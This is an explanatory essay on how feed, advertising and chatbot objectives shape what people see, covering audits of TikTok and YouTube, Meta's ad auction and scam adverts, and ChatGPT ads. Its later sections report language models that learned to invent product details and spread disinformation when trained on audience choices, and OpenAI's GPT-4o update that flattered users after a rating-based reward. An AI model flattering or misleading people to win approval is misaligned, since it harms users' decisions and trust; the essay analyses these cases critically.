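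The 31% is an estimate for whole apps, so it reflects features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as well as ranking. When experiments changed only the ranking, people spent less time on the Indian platform and on Facebook, but neither result shows how much of that time they were glad to get back. Researchers could find out by offering time limits to users of a ranked feed and users of a chronological one, and seeing which group used the limits more.

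### What a system learns from quick choices

People may also choose different things when they are hurried than when they have time to think. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this by studying prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions. They asked 981 Americans to pick films from a list in which a named stranger recommended each film. The researchers randomly assigned names chosen to suggest the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

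Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it seemed to belong to their own group. For unhurried participants the difference was 1.4 points, which was only weakly distinguishable from chance. The researchers then trained one ranking model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. On average, the model trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places above the rest, while the other model ranked them about one place above.

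A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. The preference for their own group was 0.5 points among men who were rushed and 0.8 points among those who weren't, and neither figure was statistically significant. But the model trained on rushed choices again produced the larger gap, 3.3 places compared with 1.9. These results give little support to the idea that hurry made the men more biased, but they show how a ranking can magnify a small difference. Suppose a model predicts that Ana will click on 5.0% of posts from one group and 4.9% of otherwise identical posts from another. She would hardly notice such a preference in herself, but a system that sorts by predicted clicks will put every post from the first group above every post from the second.

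The team then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 posts in their News Feed that came from a person. Among posts that users rated equally, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap among 200 users was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no bias in Facebook's friend suggestions in either country, and American users said they gave more thought to adding friends than to reacting to posts.

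A shift of about one place in 60 is small. The two Facebook systems also differ in many ways other than how carefully people make the choices that train them, so the audit cannot show that haste caused the bias. For example, the News Feed might favour close friends, who are more often of the same race. The researchers ruled out family members as the explanation, but closeness is harder to measure.

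The researchers also recorded the recent activity of 104 Americans. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The ranking was therefore more biased than users' stated preferences but less biased than their behavior. People may give answers that flatter themselves, but none of the 50 participants whom the researchers asked about the study's purpose mentioned race. Milli and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking differed from users' stated preferences, at least for political tweets.

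The weights in a ranking formula also matter because some actions may be more automatic than others. Letting a video play takes less thought than writing a comment, so a formula based on viewing time probably reflects impulse more than one based on comments. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, training a model to predict where clicks differ from those answers, and using its predictions to correct everyone's ranking. Giving more weight to deliberate actions would be cruder, because people can also put a lot of thought into a furious reply.

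### Repeated exposure to harmful themes

The difference between watching something and wanting more of it can matter a great deal when the subject is depression or self-harm. A lonely person may watch a video about despair to the end because it describes how they feel, and a system that ranks by viewing time will then show them similar videos.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested how TikTok responds, using 30 new accounts run for the first week of January 2026. Half the accounts began with searches that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half with searches for help, such as "mental health advice". Software then scrolled through 40 videos a day on each account. On some accounts it watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, on others it scrolled past those and lingered on everything else, and on the rest it watched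 every video for about seven seconds.

| How the account behaved | Mental health videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Lingered on mental health videos | about 45% |
| Moved on from mental health videos | 11% to 13% |
| Watched everything for the same time | 16% to 20% |

The searches hardly affected these shares, but they did affect the mix of videos for accounts that lingered. Those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Accounts that searched for help still received some potentially harmful videos. Accounts that moved on from the subject saw less of it, but the mix they got was no safer.

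The label "potentially harmful" is broad. It was applied most often to relentlessly cheerful advice and encouragement to self-diagnose, and somewhat less often to videos about suicide and self-harm. The language model that applied the label was also unreliable. When a person checked 100 videos, the model scored 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. But every account had searched for something related to mental health, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 11% to 20% a new user would have seen without such a search.

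Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports more alarming results for TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France. A researcher watched every post about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. Depressive videos dominated the feeds within an hour, and within three to four hours the accounts were receiving videos that romanticised suicide. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, it used three accounts for this test, and few children would follow such a rigid rule. Still, the test shows that TikTok's safeguards did not stop these videos from reaching accounts with a registered age of 13.

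Audits differ on whether young users get extra protection. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites one in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered to older users. Another, which Jamie and colleagues cite, found nearly equal rates for young people and adults. Platforms change their systems often, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) refers in its title to "poor reproducibility and short-term validity". It also describes the behaviour of test accounts as often very artificial.

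Test accounts can show how a system responds to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way or how the videos affect them. Surveys of real users provide some of this information. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian centre for young people with eating disorders, 43% of whom said they had received unsolicited videos promoting such disorders. These patients may have lingered on earlier videos about food or weight without wanting more of them.

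People can try to tell the system what they don't want. In a French poll commissioned by Amnesty International, 69% of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five reported success. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that users complain it fails to stop similar videos from appearing. It adds that even if an audit detects some change after someone presses the button, the change may be smaller than the person expected.

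### How much do users' own choices explain?

If a feed is full of extreme videos, the person watching may have gone looking for them. To separate the viewer's choices from the recommender's influence, researchers need to compare what a person watched with what the recommendations alone would have led to. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for partisan videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022, and deliberately included many with a lot of far-right content.

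For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, one chose a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one chose a random suggestion from the homepage. On average, all three watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material.

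The team also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when someone changes what they watch. After an account with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially if the far-right history was long.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers further towards the extremes in those years. Audits that only count extreme recommendations can't rule out such a push, because they don't make a comparison with a real viewer. But the study covers partisanship on desktop computers after YouTube changed its system in 2019, and its results may not hold for videos about self-harm or for an app where the next video starts when the user swipes. The real viewers had also been getting recommendations all along, so the study does not show what they would have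 watched without them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects "individual preferences" rather than recommendations. They measured preference by what people went on to watch, which again assumes that choices reveal preferences. Someone who keeps returning to angry political videos and regrets it every night would appear in their data to have a strong preference for them. The finding therefore doesn't show whether people would endorse their choices on reflection.

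### Wellbeing and young users

Most experiments on wellbeing ask people to use a platform less or give it up, so they measure the effect of social media as a whole. The average effects are small. Allcott and colleagues report that giving up Facebook for four weeks improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a later experiment, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. In their own 2020 study, participants paid to cut down also gained 0.09, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

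Allcott and colleagues conclude from the wider evidence on college students and adults that Facebook and Instagram modestly reduce happiness and increase anxiety and depression. People on either side of the dispute over young people's mental health can find support in these results, because an average reveals little about who is affected. The average gain from quitting would be 0.05 standard deviations if one person in 20 improved by a whole standard deviation and the rest didn't change, or if everyone improved by 0.05, which nobody would notice. Some parents blame TikTok for a child's death, and some of them are suing the company. An average of this size can neither confirm nor rule out their claims.

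It is also unclear whether the results apply to teenagers. Participants in the 2020 experiment were 34 on average, and none were under 18, though the effects on use were similar for those under 30. Allcott and colleagues think that adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, but may also benefit more from the entertainment and contact with others. They cite a growing number of studies in which restricting phones in schools improved pupils' wellbeing or academic results. Those restrictions also remove messages, games and other distractions from lessons, so the studies provide little evidence about feeds.

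Fewer experiments address the narrower question by changing the ranking while people stay on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on wellbeing when they switched X's ranking on or off for seven weeks. Northwestern University reported that ranking toxic posts lower in a Bluesky feed preserved people's enjoyment of the platform. Both experiments recruited Americans on networks where people go to discuss politics, so they provide little evidence about a 14-year-old who watches short videos alone at night.

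## What happens in advertising and in text written by AI?

Platforms auction some of the places in a feed to advertisers. The winner depends on both the advertisers' bids and the platform's predictions about Ana. Companies can also train language models on what people choose or approve of, and the objective then shapes the wording of a message as well as who sees it.

### How an advert wins its place

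When Ana opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach someone like her. The highest bid does not always win. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* relays the company's explanation that it combines three inputs into a "total value" for each advert. Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes the formula as

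total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click or a sale. The estimated action rate is the probability that this viewer will click or buy. Meta predicts that probability partly from the kinds of content the viewer has engaged with before, according to Jon Loomer's practitioner's guide, *How to win the Meta ad auction*. The bid multiplied by the estimated action rate is the average amount the advertiser offers per showing.

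In the invented example below, Ana has been looking at bicycles. One of the two advertisers is an honest shop. The other runs a fake clearance sale, takes buyers' money and sends them nothing.

| | Honest shop | Fake clearance sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per sale | $30 | $10 |
| Estimated chance of a sale | 0.5% | 3% |
| Bid × chance | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Relevance and quality | +$0.02 | −$0.05 |
| Total value | $0.17 | $0.25 |

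The fake sale wins even though its bid is a third of the honest shop's, because Ana is six times as likely to buy at a price no honest shop could offer. The system counts a sale when she pays, whether or not a bicycle arrives. Only the quality term can stop the fake sale from winning, and here it would have to fall below −$0.13. The fraudster could also afford to raise his bid, because he has no bicycles to buy.

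Advertisers choose which action the system should optimize for, which Meta's developer guide *Bidding* calls the optimization goal. Loomer explains that by default Meta also sets the bids, aiming for as many of those actions as the budget allows. Honest advertisers benefit from this, as do viewers who would otherwise see adverts for things they have no use for, but the system also helps dishonest advertisers find the people most likely to respond.

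### Who sees which advert

The auction can also show an advert to some groups more than others, even when the advertiser has aimed it at a broad audience. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) demonstrated this on Facebook, including with adverts for jobs and housing. Both the advertiser's budget and the content of the advert contributed to the skew.

A small budget could skew who sees a job advert. Suppose an employer wants to reach men and women equally, but many shops are bidding to reach women, so showing an advert to a woman costs two cents and showing it to a man costs one. A system that buys as many showings as it can will mostly show the advert to men. The advert's content also affects who sees it, through the estimated action rate. If men have clicked on adverts for lorry drivers more often in the past, the model predicts that they will do so again, so women see fewer of these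 adverts. The formula has no term for whether both sexes hear about the job.

Meta has since changed its system, partly under legal pressure, so the study is better evidence of how skew can arise than of how Meta delivers job adverts today.

### Scam adverts on Meta

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising, in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion. This category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Staff estimated that adverts with clear signs of fraud were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.30 per thousand showings.

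Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be frauds, but all 100 could keep advertising. If banning were the only option, a 95% threshold would make sense for a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 frauds in place (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). With an 80% threshold, that number would be 4.

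Meta introduced "penalty bids", which made suspects below the threshold pay more to win an auction. If Meta counted only half of a suspected fraudster's bid in the bicycle example, the fake sale's total value would fall to $0.15 − $0.05 = $0.10, and the honest shop would win. The fraudster would then have to bid at least $14.67 per sale to win, instead of $7.33. He could easily pay that if he took $200 from each victim. The penalty therefore removes the less profitable frauds and collects more from the rest. The documents describe a similar trade-off, in which Meta would sell fewer scam adverts but earn more from each. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the purpose was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests after the change showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

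According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match adverts to a person's interests. A click raises the formula's estimated action rate for similar adverts. The people who are easiest to deceive can therefore become the most valuable audience for the next fraudster, without anyone at Meta intending it.

Meta's policies did not cover most of the scams that police in Singapore reported to it. Staff found that 23% of the 146 examples broke the policies. The rest, which included offers of 80% off a designer brand and adverts for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had already caught. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes.

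According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said that this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If staff treated it as a hard limit, protecting revenue limited how much the team could reduce harm, which is the reverse of the constraints described earlier.

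A second Reuters report, from December 2025, provides the strongest evidence that Meta could have shown fewer of these adverts. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from Chinese companies, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

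Meta responded to the November report by saying that the documents gave "a selective view". Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said that the company had later reached a lower figure, which he declined to provide. He added that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. These are signs of real effort, but a fall in reports is hard to interpret alone. In 2023 Meta's own staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which may have discouraged some users from reporting scams.

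### Does political targeting persuade people?

Political campaigns also buy adverts, and many people fear that a campaign with enough data could find the argument that works on each voter. Targeting voters this way helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose one message shifts young voters by three points and old voters by one, and another does the reverse. If the two groups are equally large, sending everyone the same message shifts opinion by two points on average, while matching messages to groups shifts it by three. But if the first message shifts both groups by two points and the second shifts both by 1.5, matching adds nothing because the first message works better on everyone.

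The evidence suggests that targeting adds little to ordinary political advertising. A study cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) drew on 59 randomized experiments, and according to its title the effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". When effects vary little between messages and between people, choosing which message each person sees makes little difference.

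*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in conversations. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to move the participant towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale. For some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. For others, they used that information and nine further details, such as age and party, to train the model or to select its replies.

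Personalization increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point. The average increase was about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, which was 9.4 points. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

The experiments used paid conversations rather than adverts, and Meta knows far more about its users than the researchers knew about their participants. Besides tailoring arguments, a campaign can use targeting to find people who already agree and are likely to donate or vote if asked, which is the kind of prediction problem the auction handles well. The experiments therefore suggest that matching arguments to personalities adds little to persuasion, but targeting may still be worth paying for.

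### Training a model on an audience's choices

A language model writes new messages, whereas a feed or an ad auction selects from existing ones. Training a model on an audience's reactions can therefore lead it to produce false claims that no person intended.

Suppose that a company asks a model for two sales pitches for each of many products, shows both to customers, and trains the model to write more like the winners. The training adjusts the model to make each winning pitch more probable, given the description of the product. It takes no account of why the pitch won. Now suppose that 1% of the model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If p is the share of pitches with an invention, the share among the winners is

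p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

which comes to about 1.2%. If the model learned to match the winners exactly and the company repeated the process, the share would reach nearly 6% after ten rounds. If customers recognised inventions and chose those pitches only 40% of the time, the share would fall to 0.8% after the first round. As with feeds, the direction depends on how the omitted property is related to what the audience rewards.

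El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, experimented with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, played an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

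The researchers then had each trained model compete against its original version on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check the models' text for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had not improved would win 50% of the contests.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
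| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

These increases happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original model (Llama or Qwen) did not mention the material in its pitch for a watch case. The version trained with text feedback described the case as soft silicone, which was not in the product description. In another example, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

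The abstract makes the trade-off look more dramatic than the table does. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports on social media is an increase from about one post in 60 to one in 21. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in "sales" with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. "Sales" here refers to simulated customers preferring one pitch to another, not to actual purchases.

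The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more contests, and misrepresentation and populist language still rose. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populist language is a questionable measure of harm, since a candidate may honestly hold populist views.

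A small test with people supports part of the simulation. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. El and Zou did not test the election or social media results with people, and they note that real users might know enough to punish an invented claim. They checked the GPT-4o detectors on only 20 examples for each type of harm, too few to measure false alarms accurately when the harm appears in 1% or 2% of messages. The experiment shows that training on an audience's choices can make a model less truthful, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial use.

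El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. Its safeguards rejected the election task, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days, the company found that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

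OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning adjusts ChatGPT using several weighted rewards, which can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. One ChatGPT update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

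An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. Ana asks whether she should put her savings into a friend's bicycle café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If thumbs-up ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the candid answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If they make up two-fifths, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main reward.

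OpenAI had tested the new version on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The test relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product, so it would not identify flattery as a fault if users enjoyed it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery and chose to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

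In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had looked harmless separately. The company has also seen the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT recall earlier conversations, make flattery worse in some cases. It said it would add tests for flattery and let such problems block a release, even when users' ratings look good.

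### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. With two Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

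Other ways of making the models more persuasive reduced their accuracy more. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model to check the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

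The explanation seems to be that people find a large number of claims convincing. Across the eight strategies the researchers tried, each additional checkable claim went with 0.3 points more persuasion. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.1 claims per conversation. Of these, 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven claims. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate, or about one claim.

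Falsehood itself did not appear to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The models apparently became less accurate because they were producing more claims than they could get right. This resembles the earlier example of a judge that rewards long answers. A company could therefore probably remove many of the false claims without making its chatbot much less persuasive, unless too few claims remained to persuade people.

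Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, a higher share than these extremes suggest. Participants were paid, and outside a survey few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. When people do, the effect can last. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 study that cites the 59 advertising experiments reports that AI can now out-persuade expert humans in text conversations.

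### Adverts in chat assistants

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to adults in the United States who use the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

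In a chat, Ana often states what she wants, whereas a feed has to infer it from what she watches. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how ChatGPT's ad system uses what people say. A model reads the conversation and writes search queries for things the person might buy. If Ana asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although she never connected the two. The system uses the query to find adverts, filters and scores them, and sends the best to an auction. It may also show no adverts.

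When personalization is on, the model that writes the queries also uses information from past conversations that OpenAI considers non-sensitive. Users who decline personalization still get adverts based on the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI launched without personalized adverts in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

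OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The auction is second-price, so the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. It also takes relevance into account, but OpenAI doesn't specify how it measures relevance. If the auction simply multiplied each bid by the predicted chance of a click, an advertiser who bid $3 with a 2% chance would score 0.06 and beat one who bid $5 with a 1% chance, who would score 0.05. The winner would pay 0.05 / 0.02 = $2.50 per click. If the winner exaggerated enough to double its chance of a click, its price would fall to $1.25. An auction of this type therefore charges less per click for adverts that mislead more people into clicking, unless the relevance measure or a separate check catches them. OpenAI says that its auction aims to provide value for users as well as advertisers,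 and that the company is building protections against scams.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company does not show adverts to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18, and that it keeps adverts away from topics such as health, mental health and politics. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not users' conversations. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

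OpenAI also promises that adverts "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful. Keeping adverts separate from answers would prevent an advertiser from buying a favourable answer. OpenAI would still have the same incentive as Meta, because longer and more frequent conversations provide more places for adverts. Helpfulness is also hard to measure, and the GPT-4o update showed the risk of using users' approval as a substitute. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no details of them.

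The separation will be harder to maintain as assistants begin to act for their users. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. OpenAI also offers "dots", an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and, in the United States, can buy things. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI does not use information from a user's dot to target adverts, but has not ruled out placing adverts in the assistant later.

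If assistants choose what people buy, sellers will have a reason to write for the assistant instead of the customer. El and Zou point out that a seller could then train its model against simulated buyers that closely resemble the real ones, since both would be language models. Whether invented details about a watch case still increased sales would depend on whether the buyer's assistant checked them.

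## How can a designer add accuracy to the objective?

To make a feed account for accuracy, a designer needs an estimate of the probability that each post is false, P(false). The designer must then decide how much predicted engagement to give up to show fewer false posts.

### Filters, penalties and caps

A filter removes every post whose P(false) is above a chosen threshold. Suppose P(false) is 0.02 for post A, about the cycle path, and 0.60 for post B, about the bicycle ban. Ana never sees post B if the threshold is 0.5, but if it is 0.7, post B keeps its whole score and ranks first. A filter is easy to explain to an author who appeals, and no amount of predicted engagement can get a post past it. It therefore suits claims that can do serious damage in a single showing, such as a false date for an election. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes a post at 0.51 and leaves the score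 of a post at 0.49 unchanged, although the evidence about them is almost the same.

A penalty works gradually:

adjusted score = ranking score − λ × P(false)

The designer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy counts. With the 2023 weights, post B leads post A by 0.5105 − 0.1481 = 0.3624. Post B's P(false) is 0.58 higher, so post A ranks higher once λ exceeds 0.3624 / 0.58, or about 0.62. This threshold depends on the engagement weights.

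| Weights | Score of post A | Score of post B | λ above which A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, with 13.5 for a reply | 0.148 | 0.511 | 0.62 |
| 2023, with the disputed 27 for a reply | 0.283 | 1.186 | 1.56 |
| August 2026 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.13 |

If engineers adopted the August weights but kept λ at 0.62, accuracy would count far more than before. A post with post A's score of 0.077 and a P(false) of only 0.10 would lose 0.062 of that score.

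A penalty can use weak evidence, since a slightly doubtful post loses only a little of its score. But high predicted engagement can outweigh the penalty. With λ at 0.62, a post with a ranking score of 2 and a P(false) of 0.9 still has an adjusted score of 1.44, well ahead of post A.

A designer can also set a cap on false exposures and maximise engagement within it:

maximise Σ xᵢsᵢ subject to Σ xᵢP(falseᵢ) ≤ C

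Here xᵢ is the number of times the system shows post i, sᵢ is the post's ranking score, and C is the highest expected number of false exposures the designer will accept. Suppose 1,000 people like Ana each have room for one of the two posts. Without a cap, the system shows all of them post B, for a total score of about 511 and 600 expected false exposures. With a cap of 310, the highest-scoring option is to show post A to 500 people and post B to the other 500, for a total score of about 329. The cap lowers the total score by about 181 points and the expected false exposures by 290, a loss of about 0.62 points for each false exposure avoided.

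This is the same 0.62 as before. In a constrained problem like this, λ is the score the platform would gain if the designer allowed one more expected false exposure. In a real feed, λ rises as the cap tightens, because the system first makes the swaps that lose the least engagement.

A cap lets people argue about the goal in units they understand, such as one false post in every 200, and the software can recalculate λ whenever the weights change. But a cap on the total can hide large differences between users. On Facebook in 2020, a minority of users saw most of the content from repeat offenders. A separate cap for each user would prevent this, but it would reduce engagement more.

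Both the penalty and the cap count a false rumour about bicycles as heavily as a false claim about insulin, unless the designer multiplies P(false) by a measure of severity. Like the predicted probabilities of actions, P(false) has to match real frequencies, but this is harder to check because no log records which posts were false.

### Where the estimate can come from

Professional fact-checkers investigate a claim and publish a verdict with their evidence. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as costly and difficult to scale. Most posts therefore never get a verdict. The paper also notes that parts of the public increasingly distrust professional fact-checking.

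Source ratings cover more posts than fact-checks of individual articles. If fact-checkers have rated 30 of an outlet's last 100 checked articles false, the system can estimate P(false) for the outlet's next article before anyone has read it. The estimate should be below 0.30, because fact-checkers mostly choose articles that look suspicious. A source rating also penalises a low-rated outlet's true articles and misses false ones from outlets with a good record. Designers can use the same ratings to promote reliable sources, as in an experiment that inserted credible news into people's feeds.

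Slaughter and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which groups of as few as 15 ordinary people identified misinformation as accurately as professionals. Comments under a post might provide an earlier signal. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts and found that the first correcting comment appeared after a median of six minutes. X's formula counts a predicted correction in the post's favour, like any other reply, but a designer could use these comments to raise P(false) instead. However, people also call true posts false, and a campaign could do so deliberately.

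Language models can read every post within seconds. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers had a model write 1,614 corrections for posts on X. Raters across the political spectrum judged them more favourably than human corrections of the same posts. This result is encouraging, but users had already flagged those posts as possibly misleading. A classifier that covers the whole platform has a harder task, because most of the posts it checks are true.

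### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1% of posts are false, and that a classifier catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Among 10,000 posts, it catches 90 of the 100 false ones and flags 495 of the 9,900 true ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. In symbols,

P(false | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154

A filter that removed every flagged post would delete more than five true posts for each false one. A penalty does less damage, as long as it uses the probability that a flagged post is false (0.154) and not the 90% catch rate. A flag is weak evidence, so it justifies only a small change in score. If it were the only evidence against post B, a λ of 0.62 would subtract just 0.095 from B's score, and B would still rank above post A.

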